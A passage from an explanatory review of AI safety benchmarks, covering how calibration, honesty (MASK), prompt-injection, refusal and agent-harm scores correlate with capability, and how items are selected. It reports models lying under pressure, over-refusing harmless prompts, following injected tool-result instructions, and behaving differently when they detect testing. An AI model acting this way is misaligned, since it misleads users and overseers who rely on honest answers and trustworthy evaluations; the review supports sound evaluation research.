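| B | 90% | Always 80% | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| C | 60% | 100% on half the questions, 20% on the rest, and right that often | 0 | 0.08 | 0.08 |

Model B has a much better Brier score than Model A entirely because it is more accurate, even though A is perfectly calibrated and B isn't.

Ren and colleagues found that, among chat models answering MMLU questions, the Brier score had a correlation of 0.955 with accuracy, compared with 0.201 for RMS calibration error. The results for image classifiers were similar, at 0.985 and 0.152. They consider the Brier score reasonable for comparing calibration techniques on a single model, but highly misleading for comparing different models.

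In *ConfidenceBench*, ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked 15 models 200 multiple-choice questions and had them state their confidence. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro tied for the best Brier score, at 0.103. Gemini was more accurate (82.7% against 76.0%), but its smoothed calibration error was about twice as high (0.115 against 0.059).

ConfidenceBench nevertheless ranks models by Brier score, and there is a good argument for this. The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, so a model gets the best expected score by reporting its true confidence. Calibration error doesn't have this property. Model A gets a perfect calibration error by stating the same confidence every time, so users can't tell which answers to check. Model C is equally accurate and far more useful, but only the refinement term shows the difference. Dropping that term removes much of capability's effect on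 the score, but the score then misses part of what makes a confidence estimate useful for safety.

Calibration error can also correlate with capability. Across the 15 models in ConfidenceBench, the rank correlation between accuracy and a better Brier score is 0.91. The correlation is still 0.81 for expected calibration error, which averages the absolute gaps between confidence and accuracy.

Overconfidence may explain part of this. An overconfident model's calibration error can't exceed its error rate, and it equals that rate if the model is always certain. The maximum is therefore 90 percentage points for a model that is right 10% of the time, but 30 points for one that is right 70% of the time. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) ran more than 650 evaluations on models with up to 72 billion parameters. They found no correlation between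 accuracy and calibration error in base models that answered without reasoning step by step. In settings where models were mostly overconfident, they found little correlation beyond what this limit would produce.

The limit matters for the Center for AI Safety's Risk Index. According to the AI Safety Newsletter, the index averages six tests, one of which measures miscalibration on the very difficult Humanity's Last Exam. A model that is always certain could lower its risk score just by getting more answers right.

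But accuracy doesn't guarantee good calibration. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) tested five frontier models on questions from prediction markets and found that models with similar accuracy differed threefold in calibration.

### How MASK separates lies from mistakes

Tests such as TruthfulQA can't tell whether a model that makes a false statement is lying or mistaken. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, dealt with this by comparing what a model says under pressure with what it says when it has no reason to lie. MASK has 1,500 examples, of which 500 are private. Each concerns a checkable proposition, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%. The test has four steps:

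1. **Find the model's belief.** The researchers ask a neutral question about the proposition three times. For yes-or-no propositions, they also ask two related questions. If the answers are inconsistent, they record that the model has no belief.
2. **Apply pressure.** They give the model a task that creates an incentive to say something false, such as writing a press statement for an organization that would benefit from it.
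3. **Extract the claims.** Another AI model works out what each answer implies about the proposition.
4. **Compare.** If the statement under pressure contradicts the belief, the model lied. Comparing the belief with the truth gives a separate accuracy score.

A model that wrongly believes the poverty rate was below 5%, and repeats this under pressure, is therefore inaccurate but honest. (In some examples the instructions supply the relevant facts, so the first step is unnecessary.)

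Ren, Agarwal and colleagues evaluated 30 models on MASK and studied the effect of scale in 27 of them. Training compute had a rank correlation of 0.873 with accuracy and −0.599 with honesty. MASK clearly avoids rewarding larger models for knowing more, but its honesty scores still varied with scale, and tended to fall as training compute rose.

Part of the negative trend comes from the scoring rule. The honesty score is 100% minus the share of lies, so evasive answers and missing beliefs count in a model's favor, and smaller models are less likely to have consistent beliefs. These are the results for five models, in percent:

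| Model | Accuracy | Honest | Lied | Neither | Honesty score | Honest share of honest answers and lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 23.0 | 13.9 | 13.1 | 73.0 | 86.9 | 51 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 82.2 | 47.6 | 26.6 | 25.8 | 73.4 | 64 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 72.1 | 21.6 | 28.0 | 50.4 | 72.0 | 44 |
| GPT-4o | 78.6 | 21.8 | 44.5 | 33.7 | 55.5 | 33 |
| Grok 2 | 72.5 | 14.2 | 63.0 | 22.8 | 37.0 | 18 |

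The tiny Llama model had the best honesty score because it rarely took a definite position. Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave honest answers more than three times as often.

Across all 32 models in the paper's full results, accuracy has an ordinary correlation of −0.70 with the honesty score, −0.54 with the measure in the last column, and +0.21 with the share of explicitly honest answers. The +0.21 could easily be chance. All three measures separate honesty from accuracy in the same way, but they treat silence differently. When Ren, Agarwal and colleagues dropped the examples where a model had no belief, the correlation with compute was weaker but still negative. It disappeared when they also used a stricter score that counts a model as lying if it lies in any of ten attempts. The evidence that larger models aren't more honest is therefore stronger than the evidence that they are less honest.

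Newer results show large differences between strong models. Honesty scores range from about 42% to 96% on Scale Labs' *MASK* leaderboard, which uses the private examples. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 95% with reasoning turned on, while an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 56%. *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) reports scores of around 45% for most of the models it compares, but 88.3% for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. Capability alone is unlikely to explain gaps this large, so developers' training choices probably matter a lot.

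### Scoring only what a model understands

Dropping examples where a model has no belief is a form of conditional scoring, which counts only the items a model demonstrably understands. This keeps confusion from being scored as safe or unsafe behavior, but it means that different models are scored on different items.

Suppose a benchmark has 100 easy items and 100 hard ones. A weak model understands only the easy items and behaves safely on 90% of them. A strong model understands all 200 items and behaves safely on 90% of the easy ones and 60% of the hard ones. Their conditional scores are 90% and 75%, although they have the same safety rate on the items both understand. Researchers could instead compare models only on the items they all understand, but with 20 models, those items might be few and easy.

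InjecAgent, the test of malicious instructions hidden in tool results, has this problem. Its score is the share of attacks that fail among valid outputs, meaning those that the scoring program can interpret. When Wang and colleagues ran it on 22 models, the share of valid outputs ranged from 38.7% to 100% and had a rank correlation of 0.55 with capability. They calculated how the scores would change if every invalid output counted as safe, or as a successful attack:

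| Model | Valid outputs (of 300) | Score on valid outputs | If invalid outputs are safe | If invalid outputs are successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-nano | 248 | 94.0% | 95.0% | 77.7% |
| o3-mini | 300 | 87.3% | 87.3% | 87.3% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 208 | 35.1% | 55.0% | 24.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 116 | 31.9% | 73.7% | 12.3% |

GPT-4.1-nano beats o3-mini when only valid outputs are scored, but loses if its invalid outputs count as successful attacks. The smaller Llama model looks either much safer or much less safe than the larger one, depending on the rule. The choice of rule didn't change Wang and colleagues' main conclusions, but the full range of scores matters when comparing two particular models.

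### Matched pairs

Another approach is to write items in pairs that differ only in the safety-relevant feature, then score the difference between the answers. A model that has trouble with the text will usually have trouble with both versions, so much of the effect of capability cancels out.

Discrim-Eval asks models to decide, for instance, whether to approve a loan or an organ transplant, and measures how much the answers depend on a person's age, gender or race. Its correlation with capability in the 2024 study was only 0.33. AdvGLUE's altered questions can also be paired with the originals, but its score counts only the answers to the altered ones, which may be why it tracks capability so closely.

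Scores based on subtraction can also reward a useless model. A model that approves every loan treats all groups identically, and a classifier that gets every image wrong has a perfect relative corruption error because its error rate is the same on clean and corrupted images. A matched-pair benchmark therefore also needs pairs where the answer *should* change, such as when one applicant has a much lower income.

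### Counting harmless cases too

A model can do well on many safety tests by treating everything as dangerous. In R-Judge, models label records of agents' actions as safe or unsafe, and the main score is F1. This combines precision (the share of records labeled unsafe that really are) with recall (the share of unsafe records that the model catches):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall).

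Of the 571 records, 301 (52.7%) are unsafe. A program that always answers "unsafe" has a recall of 1, a precision of 0.527 and an F1 of 2 × 0.527 ÷ 1.527 ≈ 0.690. Wang and colleagues point out that this is higher than the F1 of five of the 21 real models with valid results. Those five scored between 0.30 and 0.57, although all of them could partly tell safe records from unsafe ones. o3-mini correctly cleared 97% of the harmless records but scored only 0.702.

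Balanced accuracy fixes this by giving safe and unsafe records equal weight, so a program that always gives the same answer scores 0.5. But it still correlates with MMLU scores, because recognizing danger takes skill. Accuracy on safe records alone hardly correlates with MMLU scores, but a program could get a perfect score on that measure by never raising an alarm.

Refusal tests have the same weakness if they include only harmful requests. Wang and colleagues also ran XSTest, which adds harmless prompts that look harmful. Every model refused at least 83% of the harmful prompts, so those prompts did little to distinguish between models. Refusal rates on the harmless prompts varied more, with Claude 3 Haiku refusing 60%, o3-mini 30% and every other model at most 15%.

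AgentHarm's safety score rewards incompetence as well as caution. The benchmark gives an agent harmful tasks, and the score is 1 minus the average share of each task's grading criteria that the agent meets. On a task with five criteria, an agent that tries but meets only one scores 0.8, compared with 0 for meeting all five and 1 for refusing. The benchmark records refusals separately, but they don't affect this score. When Wang and colleagues had another AI model judge refusals, the refusal rate correlated at 0.69 with the official score, so the two measures are related but not interchangeable. Giving agents harmless tasks that require the same steps would help show whether a high score reflects unwillingness or inability.

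### Flat scores that measure nothing

A benchmark that assigned scores at random would have no correlation with capability on average, and it would be worthless. Partly random scores can also look misleadingly flat. If a safety score has a reliability of *R* (the share of its variance that isn't noise) and capability is measured perfectly, then

observed correlation = true correlation × √*R*.

A test with a true correlation of 0.8 with capability and a reliability of 0.25 would show a correlation of 0.4, which is borderline low by Ren and colleagues' standard. They acknowledge that a low correlation doesn't show that a benchmark is good.

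Scores can also look flat because the test is too easy. With a single jailbreak prompt, 11 of the 22 models that Wang and colleagues tested refused every harmful request, so the test couldn't distinguish between them. Averaging over three jailbreak prompts separated them, and the test's capability-adjusted correlation with AgentHarm rose from 0.50 to 0.72.

A flat benchmark therefore needs separate evidence that it measures what it is supposed to. Researchers can repeat the test, or compare scores on two halves of the items, to see whether the scores are more than noise. They can also check whether the score responds to a change that should affect it, and whether it agrees with a different measure of the same behavior.

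MASK passes several such checks. Instructing Llama 2 models to be honest raised their honesty scores by 12.2 points for the 7-billion-parameter model and 8.8 points for the 13-billion one. When Ren, Agarwal and colleagues removed the pressure to lie and asked GPT-4o whether it had lied, its answers matched the benchmark's labels 83.6% of the time. In a sample of 150, labels based on human judgments matched the automatic ones 86.4% of the time.

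These checks don't show that MASK covers all the dishonesty people care about. It deliberately leaves out lies of omission, counting them as evasion. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) found that models often lied about something other than the proposition being tested, so some answers that MASK labels honest contain lies. According to the paper, this is less of a problem for comparing models than for identifying individual lies.

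It is also unclear how well MASK predicts behavior elsewhere. *Lies We Can See* (2026) compared 12 models' MASK scores with their win rates as an imposter in a game, a role that requires deceiving the other players. GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini had high honesty scores but roughly average win rates. The paper draws no firm conclusion, and an honest model could still be good at a game that requires bluffing.

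The link between safety scores and actual harm is usually the weakest part of the evidence. In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 79% relied mainly or entirely on pass-or-fail rates. Only 36 distinguished between levels of severity, and only 14 of those included a principled reason for the levels used.

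Pass rates also don't account for how often each kind of request occurs. Claude 3 Haiku refused 97.8% of requests related to self-harm and 95.1% of those involving hate or toxicity, but hateful or toxic requests were nearly three times as common in a collection of real conversations. Yu and colleagues multiplied the share of each kind of request that the model doesn't refuse by how common that kind is. They estimated that users would encounter unrefused hateful or toxic requests about six times as often as unrefused self-harm requests.

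## Does selecting items by how models answer them keep a benchmark flat?

Benchmark designers can also try to make a score independent of capability by choosing items according to how models answer them. The best-known method, adversarial filtering, removes the items that existing models solve. This makes a benchmark harder but not independent of capability, because more capable models go on to solve the remaining items. Designers could instead select flat items directly, keeping those whose results don't correlate with capability. The main danger is that an item can look flat by chance in one set of models and track capability in the next.

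### How adversarial filtering works

Designers turned to adversarial filtering because models were getting high scores by exploiting shortcuts, such as wording that gives away the answer. Sakaguchi, Le Bras and colleagues (2019), in *WinoGrande*, introduced an algorithm called AFLite to remove such items from a common-sense test. It worked as follows:

1. Fine-tune a language model, RoBERTa, on 6,000 of the 53,000 questions, then discard those questions. Use the model to convert each remaining question into a list of numbers (an embedding).
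2. Train 64 simple classifiers to predict the right answers from the embeddings, each on a different random set of 10,000 questions.
3. For each question, calculate the share of classifiers that get it right, ignoring those that trained on it.
4. Remove the questions with the highest shares, up to 500 at a time, as long as the share is at least 75%.
5. Repeat until fewer than 500 questions qualify for removal or fewer than 10,000 remain.

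This left 12,282 questions. People answered 94% of the final test's questions correctly, and the best model answered 79.1% correctly. *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases* (Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2020) later applied AFLite to SNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, and model accuracy fell from 92% to 62%.

Another approach is to have people write items that a particular model, the adversary, gets wrong. *Adversarial NLI* (Nie, Williams and colleagues, 2019) used this approach to build ANLI. The researchers gave each writer a short passage and asked for a statement that was definitely correct, definitely incorrect or neither. If the adversary misjudged the statement, other people checked the writer's label. The researchers then trained a stronger adversary on the new data and started another round. The adversary was a BERT model in round 1 and a group of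 RoBERTa models in rounds 2 and 3. The test sets include only statements that the adversary was confirmed to have misjudged. These made up 18% of all statements in round 1 and about 8% to 9% in the later rounds.

ImageNet-A applies the same idea to photographs. For its dragonfly images, for example, Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019), in *Natural Adversarial Examples*, downloaded 81,413 images and removed those that the classifier ResNet-50 recognized, which left 8,925. They then limited how often the same misclassification could appear, which left 1,452, and picked 80 clear images by hand.

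### Why stronger models catch up

Both tests correlate strongly with capability. In the 2024 study by Ren and colleagues, ANLI had a correlation of 0.815 with general capability, and ImageNet-A had a correlation of 0.979 with ordinary ImageNet accuracy. Ren and colleagues suggest that the two tests may have measured something distinct from capability in earlier models but no longer do. Their capability score includes two adversarially filtered tests, WinoGrande and HellaSwag.

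Models can catch up very quickly. When SWAG, another filtered common-sense test, came out, the best model scored 59% and a human expert 85%. Two months later, BERT scored 86%, according to Taori and colleagues.

The reason is that an item can survive filtering simply by being hard. Imagine a pool of 1,000 easy items and 1,000 hard ones. The adversary solves 88% of the easy items and 12% of the hard ones, so the filtered test contains about 120 easy items and 880 hard ones. A stronger model can solve 99.7% of the easy items and 88% of the hard ones. If models of equal ability make unrelated mistakes, the scores are:

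| Model | All items | Items that the adversary failed |
|---|---|---|
| Adversary | 50% | 0% |
| Another model of equal ability | 50% | 21% |
| Stronger model | 94% | 89% |

The gap between the stronger model and the other model of equal ability grows from 44 points to 68. Filtering made capability matter more because it removed the easy items that both models could solve. The same effect could explain why ImageNet-A scores rose so much faster than ordinary accuracy among classifiers better than ResNet-50.

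Attacks that adapt to each model give different results. Ren and colleagues also tested image classifiers with projected gradient descent, which calculates new small distortions for each classifier. Resistance to this attack correlated at −0.42 with ordinary accuracy. They suggest that fixed adversarial tests may be more open to safetywashing than adaptive ones.

### Objections to filtering, and the replies

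Filtering against a particular model can also be unfair. Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, ran a version of AFLite on four language datasets, using each of 18 models as the adversary. They found three problems:

- **Models did unusually badly on tests filtered against themselves.** Almost all of them fell in the rankings, typically by several places, and none rose.
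- **The rankings depended on the adversary.** On MNLI, a test like SNLI that draws on more kinds of text, most models scored 80% to 90% before filtering. After filtering with the strongest adversary, none scored above 45%, where guessing would give about 33%. With scores so close together, a few items could change the order.
- **Filtering favored disputed items.** The stronger the adversary, the less the human annotators had agreed on the labels of the items it left. Some of those items may be ambiguous or mislabeled.

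A test on which every model scores close to chance might look flat, but only because it no longer distinguishes between models. On the two datasets where most models scored well above chance, stronger models still tended to rank higher.

Bowman and Dahl (2021), in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, add that filtering rewards models for being different from the adversary, even if they are no better. A new model that makes as many mistakes, but on different items, will get a high score because the filtered test leaves those items out. Filtering can also remove whole skills from the test because the adversary has mastered them, even though the task requires them.

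Defenders reply that the surviving items expose weaknesses that many models share. DenseNet-121, which played no part in building ImageNet-A, scored about 2% on it. Nie and colleagues make a similar argument about ANLI, whose later rounds used a changing group of RoBERTa models as the adversary. RoBERTa models still scored below chance on those rounds. But weaknesses shared by one generation of models may be fixed in the next. Without any training on ANLI, RoBERTa scored 47.6% on the first round, which used BERT as the adversary.

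Another defense of filtering is that it removes shortcuts. Le Bras and colleagues found that a model trained on filtered SNLI data scored 46.3% on one set of trick questions, compared with 28.2% for a model trained on the full data. This is good evidence that filtering can improve training data, but not that scores on a filtered test will stay independent of capability. More capable models may also be better at avoiding shortcuts.

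Some of the problems have partial remedies. Phang and colleagues suggest combining several adversaries, which might make the test fairer and the rankings more stable but would cost more and still tend to select disputed items. Nie and colleagues propose adding new rounds indefinitely. This would keep the benchmark difficult, but scores from different rounds wouldn't be directly comparable, and stronger models could still do better within each round.

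### Selecting items for flatness

If the goal is a flat benchmark, a designer can select for that instead of difficulty:

1. Run a large pool of candidate items on a varied panel of models, and record every answer.
2. Calculate each item's correlation with the capability covariate.
3. Calculate each item's correlation with the safety trait that the benchmark is supposed to measure.
4. Drop the items that track capability, whether upward or downward, and keep those that still track the trait.

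Personality psychologists have faced a similar problem since the mid-20th century. People tend to agree with statements that make them look good, so a questionnaire about, say, persistence may partly measure the desire to make a good impression. Douglas Jackson, who developed the Personality Research Form in the 1960s, selected items that tracked their own scale more closely than they tracked a measure of social desirability. His differential reliability index combines the two correlations:

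index = √(*r*²scale − *r*²desirability).

For a safety benchmark, the safety trait would replace the scale and capability would replace desirability. These are three imaginary items:

| Item | Correlation with trait | Correlation with capability | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| B | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.39 |
| C | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.09 |

Item B is the best choice, although A tracks the trait more closely and C is flatter. If an item tracks capability more than it tracks the trait, the index is undefined and the designer should drop the item.

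Measuring the trait is the hardest part. Jackson could use a person's total score on the scale, but a model's total score on a safety benchmark may track capability, and items that correlate with that score would then tend to track capability too. A better measure would come from outside the benchmark, for example from pairs of models that differ only in whether they received a safety treatment that other evidence shows to work.

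Educational testers use a related check called differential item functioning. An item has this problem if people with the same level of the trait, but from different groups, have different chances of getting it right. For AI models, a researcher could fit

logit(probability of a safe answer) = *a* + *b* × trait + *c* × capability

to each item, and flag the item if *c* is clearly different from zero. If the researcher uses the benchmark's total score as the trait, this finds only the items that depend on capability more or less than the rest. If every item depends on capability to the same degree, the total score will already include that dependence, and the check may flag nothing.

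Both methods require models' answers to individual items, which developers often don't publish. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues for publishing them, and also shows why designers should read the items that a statistical method selects. In one of its examples, items from a reasoning test called bAbI clustered by correct answer rather than by the kind of reasoning they required.

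A benchmark may contain items worth keeping even if its total score tracks capability. Scores on CALM, a bias benchmark, correlate at 0.57 with scores on EntityMatching, a reasoning test. But Desai and colleagues predicted individual answers better when they gave each model a separate ability for each test. The AUC rose by 0.063, several times the usual gain for a safety benchmark paired with a capability benchmark. CALM therefore seems to measure something that EntityMatching doesn't.

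Selecting items for flatness, like adjusting scores for capability, can remove skills that are part of the trait being measured, such as recognizing a dangerous command. *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (2026) recommends working out how abilities should relate in theory, then checking whether benchmark data match. By that standard, zero correlation with capability is the right target only for traits that should, in theory, be unrelated to it.

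### Items that look flat by chance

An item's correlation with capability can be near zero because the item really is flat, or because of which models happened to be in the panel. Selecting the flattest items favors both kinds, and when new models are tested, the correlations of the second kind will move back toward their true values.

Suppose that the items in a large pool have true correlations with capability that average 0.30, with a standard deviation of 0.10. A correlation of this size measured on *n* independent models has a standard error of about *s* = 0.91 ÷ √(*n* − 1), or 0.17 for 30 models. If a designer selects items whose measured correlations average zero, their true correlations will average roughly

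0.30 × *s*² ÷ (*s*² + 0.10²),

which for 30 models is 0.22. Most of the apparent flatness was luck.

An average of 0.22 may sound harmless, but it adds up over many items, because the noise in individual items averages out while their shared dependence on capability doesn't. For a test of *k* items, the total score's correlation with capability is

*r*√*k* ÷ √(1 + (*k* − 1)*q*),

where *r* is the items' average correlation with capability and *q* is their average correlation with one another. Suppose *q* is *r*² + 0.06, where *r*² comes from capability and 0.06 from the safety trait. A 100-item test would then have these correlations:

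| Models used to select items | Items' average true correlation with capability | Total score's correlation with capability in new models |
|---|---|---|
| No selection | 0.30 | 0.75 |
| 30 | 0.22 | 0.65 |
| 100 | 0.14 | 0.46 |
| 300 | 0.07 | 0.24 |

In the original 30 models, the selected test would have a correlation of about zero. A paper reporting that figure would present the test as flat, although its true correlation with capability is only slightly lower than that of the unselected pool. (The calculation treats the errors in different items as independent and assumes a pool large enough to supply 100 such items.)

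Designers therefore need to check flatness on models that weren't used to select items. It is better to set aside whole model families, or all of a developer's models, before calculating any item correlations. A random split isn't enough, because close relatives would end up on both sides and could share the same quirks. If the designer reselects items after a disappointing result, the held-out models no longer count as new. The held-out set must also be large, since a measured correlation of zero in 30 independent models has a 95% interval from −0.36 to 0.36. ANLI's history suggests repeating the check as new generations of models arrive.

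### Selecting safety items for information

In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) provide the best evidence on how unstable item statistics can be. They collected answers from up to 192 models on eight safety benchmarks with 5,255 items in total. For each benchmark, they fitted the Epoch Capabilities Index formula, but to individual items. This estimates each model's ability on that benchmark, and each item's difficulty and discrimination, *a*, which is how sharply the item separates models with higher and lower ability.

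To test whether the discrimination values carried over to other models, they split the models randomly into halves, picked the 25 most discriminating items in one half, and estimated the same items' discrimination in the other. The items kept only 28% of their discrimination on average on AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, and 38% on HarmBench, a similar benchmark. When there are few models, an item can separate them perfectly by chance, which makes its estimated discrimination grow without limit.

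Regularization, which pulls extreme estimates back toward typical values, raised these figures to 68% and 76%. That is a large improvement, but about a quarter to a third of the apparent discrimination still disappeared. The drop might be larger for new model families, because the random halves contain many closely related models. For example, 36 of the 192 models were from Alibaba's Qwen series.

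Fonseca Rivera and colleagues also asked how many different things the eight benchmarks measure. Among the 134 models with complete data, one factor explained 47% of the variance in abilities, two explained 69%, and three explained 77%. They call the three factors refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm. The correlation between truthfulness and refusal strictness was only 0.01. The third factor is less certain, because some statistical criteria supported only two. Smaller studies can't settle such questions. When Wang and colleagues applied a standard test to five variables from 18 models, they found no reliable factors.

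HarmBench and SORRY-Bench test refusal, while OR-Bench-Hard tests over-refusal, so their scores tend to move in opposite directions. Averaging the three therefore cancels much of what they measure. A set of 25 well-chosen items reproduced the models' ranking on this average with a correlation of 0.79, compared with 0.96 after the researchers reversed the OR-Bench-Hard scores. A benchmark could look flat for a similar reason, if scores that rise with capability on some items cancel out scores that fall on others.

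Researchers can also use the fitted model to shorten tests. Three tests of 25 selected items each estimated the three abilities more accurately than random items did, although the advantage was very small for contextual harm. Choosing items one at a time, based on the tested model's previous answers, gave good estimates for several benchmarks after about ten items, which is 97% to 99% fewer than the full benchmarks contain.

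Unlikely patterns of answers can also reveal a model that behaves differently when it knows it is being tested. The researchers told models to be extremely cautious, either on all items or only on some. A check for unlikely patterns caught at least 90% of the cases where models were told to be cautious on some items, but only 35% of those where they were told to be cautious on all items. It also wrongly flagged 10% of normal models. Adding a comparison with each model's earlier results raised detection to between 94% and 97%. A model trained to evade these checks might be harder to catch.

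None of these methods selects items to keep a benchmark flat. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues select items for their information, which is *a*²*P*(1 − *P*), where *P* is the probability of a safe answer. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues, 2026) does the same for six safety benchmarks and checks, on ten held-out models at a time, whether a short test reproduces the full benchmark's ranking. If the full ranking tracks capability, a short test that reproduces it will too.

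Selecting for informative items could even strengthen the link between individual items and general capability. Suppose the ability a benchmark measures correlates 0.8 with general capability, and items depend on capability only through that ability. An item that correlates 0.3 with the ability will then correlate 0.24 with capability, while a more informative item that correlates 0.6 with the ability will correlate 0.48 with capability.

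A brief literature search found no benchmark from 2025 or 2026 that selects its items for flatness, though it could easily have missed one. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues have released their models' answers, which may provide the data for a first attempt. Someone could add a capability index, select items using some developers' models, and measure how scores on those items correlate with the index across the other developers' models.
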